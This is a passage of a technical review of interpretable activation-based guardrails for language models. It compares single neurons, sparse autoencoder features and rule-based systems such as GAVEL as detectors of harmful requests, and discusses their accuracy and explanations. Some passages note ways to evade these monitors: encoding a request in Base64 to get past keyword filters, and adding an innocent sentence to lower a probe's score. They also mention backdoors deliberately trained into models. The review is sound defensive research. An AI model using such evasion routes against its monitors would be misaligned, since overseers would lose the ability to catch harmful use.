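The readings can become misleading when two concepts occur together. For example, "dog" and "heart" together give activations of (0.19, 0.59). The readings for "dog" and "heart" are then both 0.19, while the reading for "apple", which is absent, is 0.62. These errors are tolerable if concepts are rare. If each of the five concepts occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only 0.1 per cent.

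In this example the first neuron has a positive value for three different concepts, so superposition makes it polysemantic. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a glossary by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to point out that a network could have no more concepts than neurons and still store them along directions that don't match the neurons. In either case, single neurons would be the wrong thing to look at. *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that polysemantic neurons were a major obstacle to researchers who wanted to understand a network as circuits of connected neurons, because it is hard to say what a circuit computes when each of its parts has several meanings.

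Most of the field moved to units that a second network learns from the activations, such as sparse autoencoder features, but some researchers kept working with neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes limited to k neurons, with k as low as 1, to detect properties of a text. A probe with k = 1 uses a single neuron as a detector, but they needed labelled examples to find that neuron.

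### Cammarata's challenge

Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, bullet-train noses and pool-table corners also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it.

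Cammarata's better evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He made architectural changes like those other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, kept the model's size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If limited capacity caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific cars. This is a real test of the superposition explanation, though it concerns an image model and relies on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

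In language models, he attributes most of the remaining mess to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect related patterns as it develops during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The newsletter thezvi quotes another case from the essay, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, a way of writing data as plain letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. This is relevant to guardrails because encoding a request is a common way round a keyword filter, and this neuron responded to the text despite the encoding. However, it is only one neuron, and detecting two letters is much simpler than detecting a request for a bomb recipe.

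Recursive generalisation gives good reason to expect that a patient person can explain a neuron, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use that neuron as a detector. If the "do it yourself" neuron still responds to "iy", a filter built on it could flag a question about Riyadh. That flag would be just as wrong as if the two meanings had been combined at random.

### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

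Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but thezvi notes that the two results are not directly comparable.

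For one thing, the two figures count different units. In Qwen3, as in Gemma 3, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the incoming vector, g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights, and SiLU is a nonlinearity much like Gemma's GeLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can have a large activation of either sign. These two sides are the neuron's poles, and a pole is clean if it has one main job. A neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles can therefore count as two clean poles, although most people would call it polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles.

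The models differ too. The 1.7 per cent figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 MLP neurons and no gates, so a neuron's activation gets large only in the positive direction. Cammarata has also gone back to that model, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his new estimate that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. This is the fairest comparison available because the model is the same, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different test, not from better architecture or greater size.

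The two tests measure different things. The older project had a language model write a description of a neuron, then checked how well another model could predict the neuron's activation on each token from that description alone. The newer audits check whether the text that activates a neuron has one main theme. A neuron can pass the second test and fail the first. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic, which also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. "The Titanic" summarizes its strong activations fairly well but would poorly predict its activations on ordinary text, where most of its activity is weak.

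Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what one counts as "one thing", and he wants readers to treat the percentage as a rough guide.

Other researchers have counted differently and got less tidy results. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks each description of a neuron into single conditions and groups similar ones. For neurons in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, it found about five groups per neuron before a further refinement step. It gives causation and the use of prepositions as an example of two separate groups, though a more lenient judge might well have merged them. *DUNE* (2026) gives three examples from the smallest Gemma 3, which has 270 million parameters. One neuron responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, another to web styling and conversational prose, and a third to mathematical notation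 and everyday prose. All three have numbers below 640, the width of that model's residual stream, so they may be residual coordinates, which aren't expected to respond to a single concept. If they are MLP neurons, the first would make a poor detector for chemical weapons, since it would also fire for software.

Three neurons from a model a hundredth the size of Gemma 3 27B are weak evidence about the 27B model, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons. His audit, however, covered Qwen3. Neither side has a figure for the model in the polynomial guardrail's worked example.

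### Nanda's objections and the technical paper

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports a different worry, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they understand all of it. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

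Cammarata partly conceded the point about the definition. Head Topics reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. He also argues that the exact percentage matters less than why several things share a neuron. That may be right for someone studying how networks learn, but the definition matters to someone building a guardrail, because each extra thing a neuron responds to could cause a false alarm.

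Incompleteness is a bigger problem for explanations than for detection. A detector only has to fire on harmful text and not on other text, whatever else the neuron contributes to. But a reviewer who reads "pointed objects" beside a flag learns nothing about the neuron's connection to socks.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical paper that Goodfire had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units. They judge a neuron by what it does in the model's computation, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. To find what a neuron does, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group the occasions when it fires into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one with much larger effects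 than the others. Exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent, which partly justifies Cammarata's focus on strong activations. The result is consistent with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found MLP neurons to be as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Sparsity means that a few units account for most of a computation, which shortens the list of units to examine but doesn't explain what each one means.

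In the paper, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and then wrote a description of it. The tests of these descriptions are the most relevant to a guardrail. A judge model given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a stricter test, closer to the one from 2023, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and put back activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage in the range where the neuron fires strongly.

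These results show that the descriptions are more than loose labels, but not that the neurons would be good detectors of harm, because random text is an easy comparison. Almost no random passage has anything to do with nerve gas, but a guardrail has to distinguish a request for a synthesis route from a question about the Geneva Protocol, and a nerve-gas neuron might fire on both.

Older evidence also counts against neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image network AlexNet, the main directions of variation in the activations gave more complete and easier to understand explanations than single neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that its architecture caused the result. Settling this would require a retrained AlexNet.

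### A neuron that writes "John"

Two posts on Anthropic's alignment blog, dated 23 November 2026, come closest to addressing guardrails. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) propose examining what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. They use a tool called the J-lens to interpret the fixed vector, w, that each MLP neuron writes into the residual stream. A neuron whose inputs seem unrelated often makes sense once its output vector is interpreted.

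The opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when a prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs make it look like a textbook polysemantic neuron, but its only effect on the output is to add "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates, the kind earlier research relied on, doesn't mention John.

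The example also shows why the sign matters. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds negative multiples of w. If the gate gives 4 and the other factor is −1.5, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds −6w. Someone who looked up the meaning of w, or searched for passages with the highest positive activations, would be studying positive activations, which have hardly any effect in this neuron.

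Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. By moving neurons' outputs to other layers, they also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Both findings make neurons easier to read, but they concern what neurons write, whereas a detector depends on when neurons fire. For example, the "John" neuron is clean by the output test, but it would flag text about Bible study if used to detect hacking requests.

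### From a description to a detector

The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses neurons in open-weight models as "zero-shot" detectors, which need no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that most activate each one, its automated description, and the J-lens readout of its output vector. Either an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude reviewed this material, or a simple similarity search matched it to the target.

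The "John" neuron can show how such a choice leads to a detection score, although it would be a bad choice. Say a builder wants to catch requests for help with breaking into accounts and picks this neuron because its top passages mention a password cracker. Each request has as many activations as tokens, so the builder needs a rule for combining them. Since the neuron works on its negative side, a reasonable rule is to flip the sign and take the largest value over all tokens. With eight requests and invented activations, this might give:

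| Request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Run John the Ripper on a stolen password file | Yes | 5.0 |
| Who wrote the fourth Gospel? | No | 4.0 |
| Fastest tool for cracking stolen passwords | Yes | 3.0 |
| Guess an ex-partner's password | Yes | 0.2 |
| Write a poem about autumn | No | 0.15 |
| Write an email that tricks someone into logging in | Yes | 0.1 |
| Explain a train timetable | No | 0.05 |
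| Suggest a soup recipe | No | 0.0 |

From highest score to lowest, the four harmful requests outscore 4, 3, 3 and 2 of the four harmless ones. That is 12 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the detector catches two of the four harmful requests and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones.

Taking the largest value suits neurons that matter mainly when they fire strongly, because averaging over a long request would dilute a single strong activation.

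The example also shows two ways a detector of this kind can fail. The false alarm comes from the neuron's second kind of input, which the builder should have anticipated from the J-lens readout of "John". The two misses occur because the neuron responds to only one tool, and there are many ways to break into accounts. Adding neurons for phishing and password guessing would reduce the misses, but each neuron brings its own false alarms. The builder also has to set a threshold. This doesn't strictly require labels, since ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless and the builder can choose the value that only 1 per cent of it exceeds.

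In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is about what one would expect. Keyword search misses harmful requests that avoid the listed words, and similarity search finds texts on the same subject whether or not they are harmful. A neuron in a later layer can sometimes do better because it uses the model's processing of the context, but it hasn't been tuned for the task. A trained probe can combine thousands of activations, including those that are evidence against harm, and it learns the boundary between harmful and harmless text in a particular dataset.

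That last advantage somewhat overstates how much better the trained classifiers are. Guard models lost to probes on WildGuardMix largely because the probes had learned its labels, and an untrained neuron has the same disadvantage as those guard models. The gap could be smaller on an unfamiliar kind of attack, where trained probes lose much of their accuracy. It could also stay the same, because builders who choose neurons by their descriptions can only choose them for harms they think of.

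### What a reviewer gains

Suppose a guardrail flags a request and gives neuron 2760 in layer 28 as the reason. A reviewer can look up the passages that activate this neuron most, the token it helps the model write, and the word in the request on which it fired. If the word was "Gospel", the reviewer can dismiss the flag in seconds. If the reason is instead residual coordinate 4830 in Gemma 3 27B, the reviewer has only the coordinate's number and its contribution of 0.005. The reviewer could collect top passages for this coordinate too, but there is no reason to expect them to share a theme, and the coordinate has no output vector of its own to check them against.

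Researchers can also use neurons to test whether the explanation applies to the model and not just to the guardrail. Each neuron has a known effect on the residual stream, so a researcher can switch it off or turn it up and see whether the reply changes. Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of chosen neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Altering a residual coordinate is less informative because the coordinate has no single function.

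Detectors built from neuron descriptions may also keep working after a deployer fine-tunes an open-weight model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, such as backdoors, that researchers had deliberately trained into models. If neurons keep their functions, their descriptions should largely remain accurate after fine-tuning, though a deployer would still want to check this on the neurons in question.

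The detector needs no training, but building it requires descriptions of the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B already has automated descriptions for all 458,752 of its MLP neurons. Gemma 3 27B has nearly three times as many neurons, and a builder would have to describe a good part of them before choosing any.

An operator with thousands of labelled requests would lose accuracy and save almost no computation by replacing a trained probe with a few readable neurons. Neurons make more sense for a new kind of harm with no labelled examples yet, where the alternative is a keyword list. The operator could also keep using the probe to flag requests and show reviewers which of the neurons with descriptions fired most strongly on each flagged request. This would not reduce accuracy, but the descriptions would reflect what the model detected in the request, which may not be why the probe flagged it.

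## Sparse autoencoder features as the unit of explanation

A builder who wants readable units can use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the model's own neurons. Each feature ideally has one meaning, even where superposition has spread a concept over many neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models. A guardrail built on these features could explain its decisions in words, provided that each feature has only the meaning its label gives.

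### How activations become features

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation vector x with a learned direction eⱼ for each feature, and a sparsity rule then sets most of the results to zero. One common rule, TopK, keeps only the k largest. The decoder tries to rebuild x from the features that remain:

f = TopK(e₁·x + b₁, e₂·x + b₂, …)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

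Here dⱼ is the direction that feature j adds to the reconstruction, and b and c are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the reconstruction error, |x − x̂|², as small as possible. An SAE usually has many more features than the vector has coordinates, so without the sparsity rule it could copy its input. With the rule, it has to find directions that can be combined a few at a time to describe many different vectors. The error does not depend on whether these directions mean anything to people.

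Take the mean activation from the earlier examples, x = (2, −1, 0.5), and an SAE with three features whose directions are (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8, 0). Let each feature use the same direction for encoding and decoding, and set the constants to zero. The dot products are 2.2, 0.5 and −0.4. If k is 1, only the first feature survives, and the reconstruction is

2.2 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (1.76, −1.32, 0)

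The squared error is 0.41, about 8 per cent of the vector's squared length, and the reconstruction has lost the third coordinate. The linear probe from the first section gave x a logit of 0.3, but it gives the reconstruction 0.61 because the probe has a large negative weight on the missing coordinate. A small reconstruction error can therefore have a large effect on a guardrail if the guardrail depends on the lost part.

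SAE features, like the polynomial's 64 directions, are preserved when the residual stream is rotated, as long as the SAE is rotated with it. But another SAE trained on the same model can split the activations into different features.

### A verdict with three named features

The usual guardrail of this kind is a logistic regression on feature activations, often with an L1 penalty to keep the number of features small. Suppose a builder has fitted one with three features and a constant of −1.5, and a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. The labels and numbers are invented:

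| Feature label | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and break-ins | 2.0 | 1.2 | +2.4 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.5 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Lost property | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The contributions and the constant add up to a logit of 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69, so the guardrail flags the request. A reviewer can see that the flag came mostly from the theft feature and can check whether anything in the request suggests theft. If the user had added that the keys were locked inside, the lost-property feature might have risen to 3.0. The logit would then be −0.6 and the request would pass. A thief could add the same sentence, but a reviewer can see that weakness from the table.

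The split is as exact as a linear probe's and has far fewer terms than the polynomial guardrail's millions of pair contributions. How much it helps the reviewer depends on how accurate the feature labels are. If the feature labeled "theft" also fires on car maintenance, the contributions still add up to the guardrail's score, but the explanation is wrong.

### ConceptGuard's 134 features

Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, replaced the weighted sum with logical rules. Their system, also known as ConceptGuard, uses an 8,192-feature SAE trained on the first layer's attention block in Llama 3.2 1B. They kept the 473 features with a mean activation above 0.005. They classed 339 of these as "junk" because the features fired mainly on punctuation, common words or boilerplate. One fired on "here" in a fixed phrase that opened every training prompt. The other 134 were "rich" features that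 fired on meaningful words, including one for crime, law enforcement and ways to evade it.

The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight rich features fire strongly on the same token. Aswal and Hudelot tested it on 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 250 ordinary queries written by GPT-4.1, after disguising the questions as indirect ones:

| Guardrail | Harmful prompts caught | False alarm rate |
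|---|---|---|
| Any rich feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 fire anywhere in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 8 fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 39.2% | 0% |

The best rule catches more harmful requests than Llama Guard partly because it flags many more requests overall, though Aswal and Hudelot consider it a clear improvement. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the rule would produce about 27 false alarms for every correct flag. Its measured performance may also be inflated, because Aswal and Hudelot searched for the best thresholds and rules, apparently on the same prompts they used for testing.

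The explanations are weaker than the word "rich" suggests. All 134 features fired strongly on several categories of harm, and 131 fired on the broad category of illegal and dangerous activities. The rule relies on this overlap, because it looks for tokens on which many features fire together. A reviewer would learn that eight features fired on a word, but not which kind of harm was involved.

This is a poor test of what SAEs can do. Aswal and Hudelot trained their SAE on only 1.2 million tokens, all from 1,500 harmful prompts, so training never required it to represent what distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one. They describe the system as a proof of concept and note that it uses only the first block, where features tend to be simple.

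### A gate with 21 features

*gate-gemma-2-9b-it-l21* describes a "safety gate" for Gemma 2 9B, part of elrashid's master's thesis in progress, that needs far fewer features and scores far better. An SAE turns the last prompt token's activations at layer 21 into 57,344 features, and a logistic regression uses only 21 of them to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. At a threshold of 0.893, the gate caught 98 of 100 held-out harmful prompts and flagged none of 100 harmless ones.

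The test set is small. A guardrail that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless prompts on average would still make no errors on 100 of them about one time in twenty. The gate wrongly flagged 28.7 per cent of harmless prompts that were worded to look harmful. Elrashid warns that perfect scores mostly mean the test was too easy for this model. The gate is also the strongest of a family covering 11 models.

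The gate shows that a few SAE features can be enough for a high score on plain requests. It doesn't show that they beat a simpler classifier, because the baseline was a single "refusal direction" (AUC 0.849) rather than a linear probe trained on the same examples. The gate also doesn't give a reviewer an explanation yet, because its files identify the 21 features only by number. For the tricky prompts in particular, it would be useful to know whether the same one or two features caused most of the false alarms.

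The SAE is much larger than the gate. Its encoder has about 206 million weights (57,344 × 3,584), whereas a linear probe on the same layer has 3,585. Because the SAE uses TopK, an operator has to compute all 57,344 features to know which ones it keeps. With a fixed threshold for each feature, the gate would need only 21 dot products. Both options take little compute compared with running a 9-billion-parameter model on a whole prompt.

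### Ready-made features and their labels

Few deployers will want to train and label an SAE themselves. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides trained SAEs for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 provides them for Gemma 3. These include SAEs for the 27B model used in the polynomial guardrail's worked example, so a deployer could repeat that example with SAE features in place of residual coordinates.

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a more specialised collection for Qwen2.5 3B, with written descriptions of 1,758 features covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find candidates, they wrote pairs of queries that differ only in whether a concept is present, and looked for features that fired on one query but not the other. A language model then described each feature from text that activated it. Their tool shows which described features fire on each word of a query.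 In their example, a query about selling a daughter, it shows one feature for trading and another for human trafficking.

To test the descriptions, Weng and colleagues asked a model to predict from each one which parts of a query would activate the feature. For the SAE that yielded the most safety features, predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.29, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. No other SAE they scored exceeded 0.38. Descriptions written by QwQ-32B averaged 0.19 and those written by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33, so some of the error comes from the labelling rather than the features.

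A reviewer who sees "human trafficking" beside a flag should therefore treat the label as a hint. The feature may fail to activate on some requests about trafficking and activate on some unrelated ones. This weakness matters more in a guardrail than in research, because a reviewer with many flags to check will probably not look up the passages each label is based on.

Weng and colleagues also found a conflict between accuracy and readability. They trained SAEs on the output of the same feed-forward block with different values of k:

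| Active features (k) | Increase in next-token loss | Safety features described |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.124 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.069 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0 |

None of the safety features in the most accurate SAE passed the filter. An SAE with k at 200 on the residual stream, which most guardrails read, increased the loss by 1.09, roughly tripling perplexity. Choosing an SAE for its clear features also determines how much of the activation vector it discards.

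### Linear probes against SAE probes

In the most relevant comparison for a guardrail, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples, some with jailbreaks added, from HarmBench and Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to write a harmful instruction in capitals without carrying it out.

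An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a probe with only a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns.

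One possible reason was that the original Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had not been trained on the models' own replies. Fine-tuning the SAEs on such replies closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar test data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar set, so the reconstruction must have lost something that mattered mainly for new kinds of prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks, which makes this kind of loss hard to predict.

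The Gemma 2 gate looks less impressive because Smith and colleagues found that a plain linear probe one layer earlier in the same model was also almost perfect.

Two other groups found an advantage for SAE features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, the classifiers that used features did as well as those that used raw activations, or slightly better. On translated or encoded versions of the prompts, the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. On human-written prompts, however, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better in a test on Claude 3 Sonnet.

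In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared similar classifiers on GPT-4o. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes beat probes on raw activations when the operator could not run extra computation for each request. When the operator could, they recommended an ordinary probe and a short prompt asking the model whether the text belonged to the category. David and Fomin later found that the same kind of prompt helped on Gemma 4 12B.

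### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement stems from how probes combine activations across tokens. In both studies that favoured SAEs, the features did best with max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. The "John" detector did the same with its neuron. Bricken and colleagues found that max-pooling gave features their advantage on the synthetic prompts.

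Smith and colleagues gained little from combining information across tokens. They suggest that Gemma's activations at the token that ends the user's message already contained the evidence of harmful intent, so earlier tokens added little. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also weakens the case for SAEs. It reports that they sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Where SAEs had seemed to help by combining many tokens, simple baselines achieved similar results.

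Goodfire, which has an interest in the answer because it develops interpretability tools, objects that such tests mostly used clean labels and data close to the training set, so they may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. The results on translated bioweapons prompts partly support this objection. But Smith and colleagues deliberately tested harmful requests that were unlike the training data, and the SAE probes did worst on them. Goodfire's own case concerns detecting personal data, which may well be easier to match to single features than harmful intent is.

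All three groups' results are compatible with the view that SAE features can make a competitive classifier, especially with max-pooling, but that a builder who only wants accuracy should start with a well-made probe on raw activations. Bricken and colleagues similarly describe raw activations as a strong baseline and say that features add considerable complexity. They also trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it performed about as well as the features did. They suspect that this residue still contained remnants of the features, so the result doesn't prove that the SAE missed whole concepts. It does mean that a list of active features can leave out a lot of usable evidence of harm.

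### Features that are silent on the prompt

A guardrail that checks only the prompt can also miss features that become active later. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, examined ten safety-related features in Gemma 2 2B. The features came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Some fired while the model wrote its reply but not on the prompt, and three had zero activation on the refused prompts tested. A prompt-time monitor built on those three features would presumably miss those requests, although other features or a dense probe might still catch them. The study used a base model without chat training, so the pattern may differ in deployed models.

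### What the labels are worth

The best-supported use of named features is finding misleading cues before a guardrail is deployed. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature detecting question marks was one of the best at separating their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for academic formatting that counted as evidence of harmlessness, and used it to show that both of their classifiers could be fooled. Simpler methods may find such cues too, but a builder who already has an SAE can check for them quickly, and a wrong feature label does little harm when someone will read the examples anyway.

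Feature labels on live verdicts are harder to justify. The SAE behind Tillman and Mossing's probes had 512,000 features and was pre-trained on 136 billion tokens, then fine-tuned on 7.7 billion. A deployer can avoid most of that training by using a public SAE, but the reconstruction error and uncertain descriptions remain. Bricken and colleagues tried to make the reasons for a verdict easier to follow by using small decision trees. One tree had three features, all about dangerous pathogens and how to handle them, and a person could read the whole rule at a glance. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression on the same features.

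The case for SAEs over neurons has also weakened. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues called MLP neurons the next best alternative, less interpretable and less specific than features. Arora and colleagues have since found neurons to be just as sparse, and neurons come with the model and introduce no reconstruction error. SAE features are still worth trying where no single neuron matches the harm, or where a deployer already has a public SAE with good descriptions. None of these projects tested whether reviewers who see the feature names judge flags more accurately than reviewers who see only a score.

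## GAVEL and kNNGuard: verdicts explained by rules or by similar examples

People label an SAE's features after it has learned them, so the labels are often imprecise. A builder can instead choose the concepts first and train a detector for each one. GAVEL does this and uses written rules to combine them. kNNGuard needs no named concepts, because it compares each request with a small set of labelled examples. Both let a deployer make at least some changes to what the guardrail blocks without retraining it.

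### Naming the concepts first

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) defines 23 "cognitive elements", which are things a model may be doing or discussing at a given token, such as "create content", "threaten", "personal information" or telling the user to click on something. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where defenders share detection rules for tools such as Snort and YARA. The researchers presented GAVEL at the security conference Black Hat USA in 2026, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes it as still a research project.

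To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts for each element, for example threatening sentences for "threaten". They then told the monitored model to think about making threats while revising each sentence, and recorded its attention outputs as it wrote. They took these outputs from consecutive middle and later layers (13 to 26 in Mistral 7B) and joined them into one vector per token. They also tried MLP neurons from about the same layers. With MLP neurons, the detector caught 82.3 per cent of misuse on average, compared with 95.5 per cent with attention outputs, though more than half of the gap came from one category, racist content.

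The detector is a small recurrent network that reads five tokens at a time and gives each element its own probability. Several elements can be present at once, even though each training text illustrates only one.

### A phishing rule, from tokens to verdict

GAVEL's rule for phishing is

refuse if "create content" AND ("click" OR "provide information" OR "personal information")

Suppose a user asks for a text message that pretends to come from a bank, and the model starts writing one. With invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5 for every element, the detector might return:

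| Words written | Create content | Click | Provide information | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dear customer, your account | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| is locked. Click this link | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| to confirm your card number | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

After the first four words only "create content" is present, so nothing happens. Then "click" passes its threshold and the rule fires, so GAVEL can stop the reply before the model asks for the card number. In the experiments, an element that had appeared once usually counted as present for the rest of the conversation, so the elements in a rule didn't have to appear at the same time.

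A reviewer sees the rule, the elements that satisfied it and the words where each one appeared. The reviewer can also easily spot the rule's weaknesses. A charity's newsletter with a donation link satisfies it, and so does a CV, which is written content full of personal details. In a long chat, the model could write a poem in its first reply and mention a button to click in its twentieth, and the rule would still fire. Rozenfeld and colleagues note that a shorter memory would help with this.

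GAVEL also prints the rule in two forms that disagree. The readable version includes an instruction to grant access, while the logical formula has an instruction to provide information. The mismatch is probably a slip, but an auditor needs to know which version the software runs.

### How well the rules detect misuse

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote nine rules, covering phishing, database attacks, delusional conversations, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda and three kinds of scam. For each rule, GPT-4.1 wrote 500 harmless conversations on related topics and 150 misuse conversations, 50 of which were for setting thresholds. The table gives averages on Mistral 7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that pass.

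| Guardrail | AUC | Balanced accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | below 1% |
| Classifier for the nine misuse categories | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 69% | 0% |

GAVEL's detection rate ranged from 86 per cent for tax scams to 100 per cent for romance scams and anti-LGBTQ content.

The comparison with OpenAI's service is little help in judging rules, because the service scored exactly at chance in five of the nine categories and presumably has no policy for them. The misuse classifier is a better comparison because it uses the same kind of activations as GAVEL but learned the nine categories directly. GAVEL's advantage over it is mostly in false alarms. Over half of the classifier's false alarms came from phishing, where it flagged 35 per cent of the harmless conversations, possibly because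 it was trained only on misuse.

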